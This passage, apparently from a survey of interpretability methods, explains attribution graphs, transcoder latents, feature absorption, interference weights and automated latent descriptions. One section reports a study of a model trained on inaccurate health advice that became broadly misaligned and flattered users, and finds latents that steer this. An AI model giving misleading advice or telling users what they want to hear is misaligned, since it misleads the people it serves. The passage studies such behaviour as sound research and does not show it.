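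To draw the graph, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed and add the reconstruction errors back in. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times the virtual weight between them, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuits. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation.

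Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, then multiply along each path to the output. If one latent supplies 0.6 of the input to "Austin", and a second supplies 0.5 of the first latent's input, the second has an influence of 0.3 on "Austin" along this path. A latent's total influence is the sum over all its paths. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

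### Grouping latents by hand

The researchers then label the remaining latents, mostly by hand, because they found human labels more reliable than automated ones. They base each label on the latent's activating examples and logit weights and, for more abstract latents, on its connections to other latents. They also group latents that play similar roles on the prompt into supernodes.

The small model in *Circuit Tracing* completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, and all three latents promote the same later latents, so the researchers treat them as one. Labels based on examples of text where these latents fire would mention the word "digital" but probably not its first letter.

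Groups can also include latents whose usual label has nothing to do with the prompt. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one latent in the group for Jordan fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. Labelling it from its strongest examples would therefore suggest the wrong role for this prompt.

Latents grouped under one name can behave differently. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Each latent that promoted "during" fired on only some of the prompts, so "say 'during'" was too general a label for any of them. The grouping also depends on the prompt and the question being studied, and no automatic method the team tried could produce all the groups they needed.

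### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have first identified Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

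The researchers grouped the latents under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Latents with a label beginning with "say" promote that kind of word. In the graph, the "Dallas" latents activate the "Texas" latents, and the "capital" latents activate the "say a capital" latents. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these two steps.

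The researchers tested the graph by pushing groups of latents to negative values in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" almost unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with a capital.

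Next they made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of latents for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

Getting the model to answer with the capital of one particular other state is stronger evidence for the label "Texas" than suppression alone, because damaging almost any important part of the model could make "Austin" less likely but would rarely produce that other capital. The changes in the model's answers are also better evidence than the changes in other latents, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the latents must respond as the graph's direct links predict. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

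The researchers also swapped in latents for places that are not US states. These swaps sometimes needed a larger intervention to change the answer, which suggests that the later steps work best with a state. Activating examples for the "Texas" latents would not show this.

### A latent that adds 6 and 9

The tests confirmed the labels in the Dallas example, but the researchers had to correct a label when they studied addition. Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from the activating examples of a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku that it stood for "the sum ends in 5", because the next number usually ended in 5.

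They then ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The latent fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. In the graph for 36 + 59, latents for the last digit of each number activate it, and it activates a latent for sums that end in 5. Another latent that responds to 7 and 8 also promotes answers ending in 5. The original label did not distinguish one way of reaching a sum that ends in 5 from the result.

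A latent's place in the graph can be enough to rule out such a label. Suppose a latent reads both digits directly, so that its pre-activation $p$ is a constant plus one term for each digit. Then

$$p(6,9) + p(7,8) = p(6,8) + p(7,9)$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the latent fires on 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, both values on the left are above its threshold, so at least one value on the right must be too. But 6 + 8 is 14 and 7 + 9 is 16. A latent that fires on every sum ending in 5 would therefore also fire on some other sums. The network needs an intermediate step, and latents for particular pairs of digits provide it.

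The researchers could have found the error without a graph, since the test on 10,000 sums only required varying the input and recording the latent's activation. The graph was more useful for explaining why the latent also fires on astronomical tables and academic citations, examples that a reader might otherwise dismiss as noise or label separately.

One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year. The graph for this text includes five latents from the arithmetic circuit and latents for when the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995, as expected from the corrected label.

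Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes of this kind when studying addition, even though it has only a limited set of cases to check. They expect more mistakes with vaguer concepts, such as refusals, where nobody can test every possible input.

### Latents for known and unknown answers

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of latents behind this reply and called them "can't answer". These latents activate on examples in which an AI assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks information. The examples alone suggest that the latents fire because the model has detected a gap in its knowledge.

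The graph supported a different explanation. Latents that fire on almost any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" group, so the group is active by default. Latents for familiar people and answerable questions suppress it. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents were inactive or weaker. The model declines to answer about Batkin largely because nothing has suppressed the "can't answer" group.

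Attribution graphs show only active latents, so a graph of the Jordan prompt would normally omit latents that had been switched off. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts, and someone who examined only correct answers might never have noticed them.

They called one of the suppressing groups "known answer", but a later example suggests this label is too strong. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one that he didn't write. Several latents in the group were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. "Familiar name" would fit this case better, since the latents were active for a name familiar to the model even though its answer was wrong.

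Other interventions only partly supported the account. Activating the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, but activating latents for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects also required pushing latents far beyond their normal activations. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

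### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from prompts where the method had worked. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even the successes cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also don't explain, for example, why attention heads attend where they do. So for most prompts, a researcher can't count on a graph to show what a latent does.

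The method is now available outside Anthropic. According to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package circuit-tracer computes these graphs for any model that has suitable transcoders. Users can label the nodes in a browser, then test the labels by setting latents to chosen values and seeing how the output changes. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that version 0.2.0 added support for cross-layer transcoders, which other researchers have released for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

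### Latents behind misaligned completions

Researchers who only want to know which latents contribute to an unwanted behaviour can score the latents without drawing edges between them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that the company had trained to give inaccurate health information. After this training, the model also behaved badly on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to good ones.

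Let $a$ be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ its average over many texts and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a completion, which is lower when the completion is more likely, and $g$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. The latent's score is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This is attribution patching with the average activation as the baseline. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the activity along $d_i$ returned to its average. A latent scores highly if the completion is sensitive to its direction and the prompt has unusually high activity along it. A gradient alone would also pick out latents that could cause the completion but are not active on the prompt.

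They calculate the score for both completions and subtract. Since the prompt is the same, so is $a$, and only the gradients differ:

$$\Delta\delta_i = -\big((g_{bad} - g_{good}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Suppose the activity along $d_i$ is 3 above average, and each unit of activity lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2 and raises the loss on the good one by 0.1. The scores are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. Comparing the latent's activations on the prompt would show no difference. The researchers average these score differences over tokens and pairs, then select the 100 latents with the highest averages from an SAE that typically has 2 million.

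The selected latents often promoted tokens that fit the bad behaviour, such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". As a separate check, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Suppressing many of the latents made the misaligned model behave better, and amplifying many of them made a well-behaved model behave worse.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared these latents with 100 others chosen by an older method, which picks the latents whose activations differ most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger. They don't find this surprising, because a latent's activation can change during training without affecting the behaviour. Attribution also needs only one model. But they steered only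 with the top 100 latents from each method, so the experiment doesn't show how many influential latents both methods missed.

A second experiment used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The highest-scoring latent was the same as in the first experiment. Amplifying it increased misaligned behaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Both increases were larger than those from any other latent the researchers tested.

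GPT-5 described this latent's strongest activating examples as long political arguments about policy, government and ideology. That description alone gives little reason to connect the latent with flattering a user. However, its logit weights promote "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text. The researchers therefore named it "provocative", which describes its effect better than "political argument" would.

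The study didn't trace what activates the latent or how it influences the answer, so this label is based on output effects and not on a full circuit. The attribution score also leaves out the SAE's encoder and measures activity along the decoder direction, whether or not the latent fires. A prompt can therefore score highly for "provocative" even if the latent is inactive on it, and the latent's activating examples would include no text of that kind.

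## Whether connections between latents are sparse and faithful

A latent can stay inactive on a text that contains what it seems to detect. Its label is then wrong about that text, and so is any circuit that relies on the label. Spelling is a good test for such gaps because whether a word starts with "S" is not a matter of judgement. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used spelling to test hundreds of SAEs.

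### Feature absorption

They gave Gemma 2 2B lists such as "tartan has the first letter: T", "mirth has the first letter: M" and "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words starting with that letter from the residual stream at the last word ("dog"). They then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to it. In every SAE, the latents detected first letters less well than the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, and in the least sparse the reverse was true.

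In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of "short", and anyone who read its activating examples would label it with that word.

Latent 1085 also passes the information that the word starts with "S" to the rest of the model. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the "S" probe is 0.12 (identical directions would give 1 and perpendicular ones 0). This is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction to the residual stream. Removing it reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues took the "S"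 component out of its decoder direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They call this feature absorption and show that the sparsity penalty encourages it. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", with length 1 and at right angles. In the obvious dictionary, each direction has its own latent. The word "short" has activity $f_1 + f_2$, so both latents fire at 1 and the total activation is 2. Now change the dictionary by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

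$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On "short", the first latent now fires at $1 - \delta$ and the second still fires at 1. The reconstruction is still perfect:

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The total activation falls to $2 - \delta$, and nothing changes for other words that start with "S". The penalty is therefore lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the first latent doesn't activate on "short". This proof assumes that $d_2$ can grow longer, which many SAEs don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, full absorption still lowers the total from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

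To find absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's latents did not fire. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its decoder direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or the letter's main latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

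Absorption makes circuits larger and less regular. A circuit for words starting with "S" needs latent 6510 for most words and a different latent for each exception. However, causal tests also exposed this problem, which is hard to see from the examples that activate each latent. The examples for latent 6510 can't include the words it misses, and the examples for latent 1085 don't suggest a connection to spelling.

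Absorption might also be visible in the weights. Since $e_1$ contains $-\delta f_2$, de-embedding latent 6510 should give "short" an unusually low score for a word that starts with "S". Chanin and colleagues suggest using the mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but note that the mismatch could have other causes.

### Circuits that omit the most important latent

A follow-up experiment tested, on the same task, how often a small circuit would leave out the latent that matters most. It used words starting with "E" and an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The experimenters used attribution patching with a zero baseline to score each latent's effect on the model's preference for "E" over other letters. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two latents scored about ten times as high as any other, so a sparse circuit would probably contain only those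 two. But on about 20 per cent of the prompts, including one about the token "Env", a different latent had the highest score.

If these other latents had absorbed the letter, their decoder directions should overlap with those of the two main latents. The missing latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main latent in only 6 per cent of the failures, compared with nearly a quarter of latents in general.

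The threshold is so low that a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would exceed it with at least one of the two main latents about 22 per cent of the time. The figure for latents in general is therefore close to chance, and the missing latents overlapped with the main ones less than chance would predict. Ordinary absorption doesn't seem to explain the missing latents. They may be backups that promote "E" when the main latents don't, as the experimenters suggest, or they may identify the whole word so that later layers can look up its first letter, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

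Perpendicular decoder directions also don't prove that the pathways stay separate, because a later latent can read from both directions. The 20 per cent figure describes a circuit the experimenters expected to find but did not build and test. One of the main latents could have come second on a failed prompt and still contributed a good deal. Even so, the result shows a risk in averaging over prompts. A latent that matters only for "Env" would barely count in the average circuit, even though it mattered most on that prompt.

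### Interference weights

Researchers who read connections directly from the weights instead find too many. The 30 million latents in Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them, and some of these weights are large by chance. If two latents never fire on the same text, even a large weight between them has no effect. Such weights are called interference weights, and some of the 512 connections found in the two-layer model may be examples.

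Ameisen and colleagues saw the problem in a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the earlier latent is when the later one fires, and called the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For an earlier latent $j$, a later latent $k$ and a virtual weight $V_{jk}$, it is

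$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k]}\,V_{jk}$$

The fraction is the average activation of latent $j$ over a data set, with each token weighted by the activation of latent $k$. Here are four invented connections to the same later latent:

| Earlier latent | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
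| C | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Latent A has a large weight but never fires together with the later latent, so it drops out, as intended. For the game latent, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a latent for ultimate frisbee.

C and D show the method's weaknesses. C has a tiny weight but scores highly because it is very active whenever the later latent fires. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so TWERA does more to the ranking than remove interference. D scores zero because it suppresses the later latent so well that the two never fire together. The "known answer" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suppress the "can't answer" group, could partly disappear from a ranking for this reason.

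Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the scores depend on the data set. Suppose the table was calculated from English web pages, but A has an average activation of 4 on source code that activates the later latent. A's score on code would be 2.0, which might put it at the top of the list. One reason to read weights was to find triggers that the examples don't contain, and TWERA would give those triggers low scores.

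Coactivation is only indirect evidence that a weight is interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested individual weights in a one-layer transformer. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to its MLP and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and output logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, or how much removing the weight raises the model's loss.

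The strongest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. However, it is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from that token. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead puts plausible continuations in capital letters, such as "T" and "E", at the top. Raw weights are not always misleading. The largest weights from a latent for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful.

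For another latent, the raw weights would have been misleading about what activates it. It fires on line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token is small. A second path through attention cancels the position weights almost exactly. The most effective weights include negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies a similar signal on line breaks and other whitespace in code, but because of the negative weights, the latent needs a stronger signal to fire on other whitespace.

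Removing interference did not leave a sparse circuit. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. Preserving 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4 per cent of the weights, or 8 million, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units for a sparse description. Their transcoder also contains several latents with more than one meaning, so a better transcoder might give a sparser result.

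Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem because they include only latents that are active on the prompt, but they treat the attention weights on that prompt as fixed.

### Why a head attends where it does

On some prompts, most of the interesting computation happens in attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. They then found three latents that seem to fire on the correct option in such questions, and interventions showed that these latents were important. Someone interpreting them from the graph would probably have missed their role, because they seem to act by changing where the model attends.

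Researchers can fill this gap by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, as Ge and colleagues did for the "Web" latent. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this decomposition to attribution graphs, so a graph can show why a head attended to a position as well as what it copied from there.

The number of pairs of latents makes this difficult. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active latents per token, which could mean about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. The behaviour may also be spread over several heads, in which case the pairs for any one head could be misleading.

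More recent methods approach the same problem differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) made explaining each head's attention a central part of their circuit-tracing method, ACC++. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into interpretable parts. It then measures how much each part contributes to the attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. Without a measure of the unexplained share, a few interpretable parts can make an explanation look more complete than it is.

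*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then compared ten attribution graphs with those for the original. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90 per cent of the total attribution. But the retrained model's circuits help to interpret a latent in the original only if both models compute it in the same way.

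Transcoders replace only the MLP layers, so replacing the whole model would also require a substitute for attention. One design, the multitoken transcoder, encodes latents at earlier tokens and moves their activations to later tokens, using a separate mixture of the original heads' attention patterns for each latent. A single latent could then capture a function that is spread over several heads. However, the attention patterns still come from the original model, so the replacement doesn't explain them.

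### Reconstruction error

Errors limit even graphs that don't depend much on attention. Two scores measure how much of a graph relies on them. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only along paths without error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the scores were as follows:

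| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If 80 per cent of each node's input avoids errors, a path with two links keeps 64 per cent of its influence and a path with four keeps 41 per cent. Cross-layer transcoders do better partly because their paths are shorter.

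Newer designs have brought small improvements. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates active latents dynamically across layers. With 360 latents per token, it scored an average of 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a layer-by-layer method over 100 prompts.

Averages can also hide prompts for which a graph is useless. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the latents related to refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on such unusual text, where activating examples are also least likely to help.

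Ameisen and colleagues also tested the connections, because a small error doesn't guarantee that they are right. They removed latents from the original model and measured how the activations of later latents changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and to the simplified model that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more in later layers. Direct links are therefore better supported than long chains, though any particular link could still be wrong.

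David Udell's study of GPT-2 small raises the further question of whether the connections explain anything to a reader. He used gradients to score latents and edges on five prompts, then looked at the latent with the largest effect on each prediction. He argued that if that latent doesn't explain the prediction, the rest of the circuit can't either. By his count, it matched the model's top prediction in only two cases, the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and the word "question" in Hamlet's famous line. For "Make America Great", which the model completes with "Again", the top latent promoted capitalised transition words.

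The connections were no more informative in the two successful cases. The strongest connections to the "closing bracket" latent came from two latents with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Two of these three were also at the top of the list for the "question" latent. Since the causes are largely the same for both latents, they can't explain why one promotes brackets and the other promotes "question".

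Udell's test was demanding, and its sample was small, with five prompts and one top latent for each. For example, he didn't count a latent for surnames that follow "Michael" as a success for "Jordan". His scores also use a baseline of zero, so latents that are active on almost any text get credit, though a contrasting prompt might have removed them. But his criticism applies to many circuit diagrams, which can look like explanations when the node labels fit the topic, even if the edges add nothing. He also found that removing some interpretable latents had sensible effects on the output, so their downstream role can be clear even when their causes are not.

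### Neurons instead of latents

A circuit made of neurons has no reconstruction error, but in Marks and colleagues' experiments such circuits needed many times more nodes than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that these comparisons should have used the neurons' activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the output matrix has already mixed the neurons together.

They repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form, and tested each circuit for both faithfulness and completeness. Completeness, which here differs from the graph score, is the share of the preference that remains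 when they set the circuit to its average value. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The completeness test would expose backup pathways like those that may exist in the "E" task, because they would let the model still do well without the circuit.

Using neuron activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which made neuron circuits about as sparse as SAE circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they had selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison doesn't test neurons selected by their effect on the output.

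The connections were much less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. That is about 100 edges per neuron, far too many to read as an explanation.

They also looked for neurons that contributed to the answer "Austin" when the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups similar to the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found with latents in a different model, and steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. One neuron had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". For most of 50 similar questions, changing its activation could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The description covers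 only where the neuron fires, but the intervention suggests that it helps the model get from a state to its capital.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". Its replacement models keep only a limited number of the MLP's own neurons in each layer and add small trained corrections, such as a linear path from the layer's input. If many latents do correspond to single neurons, a transcoder adds less beyond the original neurons than its much larger dictionary suggests.

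These results mean that a small circuit is weak evidence that the model computes with the latents in it, since a different set of units can give an equally small one. They fit the earlier evidence that SAEs don't find a single correct set of units, but they don't show that the labels on latents are wrong. The case for neurons is also limited, because subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and a neuron that affects the verb there may do something unrelated on other texts. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

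A researcher interpreting a single latent can trace its causes to neurons rather than to other latents, which leaves no reconstruction error upstream.

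## Whether circuit information improves automated descriptions

The case studies show that tracing can correct a label, but each covers only a few latents that researchers chose and interpreted by hand. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether circuit information helps across many latents. They described each latent twice, once from activating examples alone and once with circuit information, and scored both descriptions on the same four metrics, which several of the researchers had helped to develop.

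### Four scores for a description

The scores come from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and all four rely on a language model as evaluator.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough for someone to write texts that activate the latent. The evaluator writes such texts, and the researchers compare the latent's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. They pair each written text with each random one. If the written text activates the latent more strongly in a share $p$ of the pairs, the score is

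$$|2p - 1|$$

A description whose texts win 90 per cent of the pairs scores 0.8, and one whose texts win half of them scores 0.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts only. The researchers draw some texts from the latent's strongest activations and others from lower in its activation range. The evaluator rates each text as clearly, partly or not expressing the described concept. The researchers then discard the partial cases and check whether texts that clearly express the concept activate the latent more strongly than texts that don't express it.

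Purity uses the same rated texts to measure whether the latent's strong activations are exclusive to the concept. The researchers rank the texts by activation and calculate the average precision,

$$\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ texts that express the concept and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts found among them. Suppose two of five texts express the concept, and they have the strongest and third-strongest activations. The precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, so purity is 0.83.

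Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent makes the model write about the concept. The researchers set the latent to several multiples of its highest observed activation and have the model continue random texts. If the concept appears in a share $R_0$ of the continuations with the latent at zero, and in at most $R_{max}$ with any other setting, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

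For example, an increase from 10 to 28 per cent gives 0.2. This measure is narrower than circuit faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces what the model computes.

The surname latent, labelled "names of parties in legal proceedings", could receive widely different values on the four scores. Short texts written from that label might mention each surname only once and leave the latent inactive, which would make clarity low. Responsiveness could still be high, because natural court reports activate the latent more than most texts. Novels and football reports with repeated surnames would lower its purity. Amplifying the latent would produce reporting verbs instead of legal prose, so faithfulness would be close to zero.

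Puri and colleagues found a similar split in a unit that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Texts about belts didn't activate it, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated it mentioned a belt. They also found that selecting neurons by an older score, based on how well a model could simulate the activations, was a poor substitute for using the four scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top tenth of neurons by that older score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

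Tian and colleagues showed that some latents don't fire on texts that people can't distinguish from their activating examples, so even a perfect description of these latents would score low on clarity. But their preliminary experiments also suggest that automated descriptions often reduce clarity. When they added a description to the activating examples in the prompt, the language model wrote texts that were less likely to activate the latent. They thought some descriptions were too general.

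The evaluator also introduces errors. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79 per cent of those it rated as clearly expressing it. Small differences between two methods may therefore be due to evaluator error.

### WeightLens: descriptions from the weights

*Circuit Insights* introduces two methods. One of them, WeightLens, describes a transcoder latent from its weights, including its fixed links to earlier latents. It requires neither a collection of texts nor an explainer model.

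WeightLens first de-embeds the latent and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores as possible triggers. It then uses the logit weights to list the tokens that the latent promotes. Next, it calculates the links to the latent from every latent in earlier layers and keeps those at least three standard deviations from the mean. The tokens already listed for these earlier latents become further candidates, so the method has to work through the layers in order.

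Next, WeightLens runs each candidate token through the model by itself and drops those that don't activate the latent. A standard language tool then merges different forms of the same word, and the resulting tokens form the description. The promoted tokens are optional because running a token through the model can't confirm them.

A latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on forms of "all" illustrates why the links matter. Its highest de-embedding scores were for "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. But it had a very strong link from a latent in layer 18 whose top tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". An attribution graph for "The team completed all" confirmed that the layer 18 latent contributed strongly.

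WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. The share was lower in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where more latents depend on context. Neuronpedia's descriptions, which are based on activating examples, scored poorly for the latents without a validated description. WeightLens therefore helps mostly with latents that already have comparatively good descriptions based on examples.

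The table gives average scores over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 250 latents per layer. MaxAct\* is Puri and colleagues' own example-based method, which gives the explainer 15 texts drawn from the latent's 1,000 strongest activations.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
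| MaxAct\* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity in every layer. Its responsiveness was equal to or slightly below that of the baselines up to layer 10 and mostly higher from layer 12. Its purity was lower on average, because a latent that fires on a token in isolation may also fire on other things in context.

For example, Neuronpedia describes one latent in layer 3 as "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing plots. WeightLens found a strong link to this latent from an earlier one for "plots" and "plotted", which pointed to the plotting code. Its validation step discarded both tokens because neither activated the later latent on its own. It kept "receptor", which does activate the latent and also appears in many of its strongest examples. The resulting description was correct about "receptor" but omitted the plotting code.

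The validation step may also explain much of the gain in clarity. Every word in a WeightLens description has already activated the latent, so text containing those words will probably activate it. The example-based descriptions were not checked this way. Running the whole vocabulary through the model one token at a time, as Dooms and Wilhelm did for GPT-2 small, would produce a similar list without circuit information. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of reading the weights from the benefit of testing the candidates.

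### CircuitLens: descriptions from traced examples

CircuitLens, the second method, also covers latents that depend on context. It starts from activating examples but traces each one before passing it to an explainer model.

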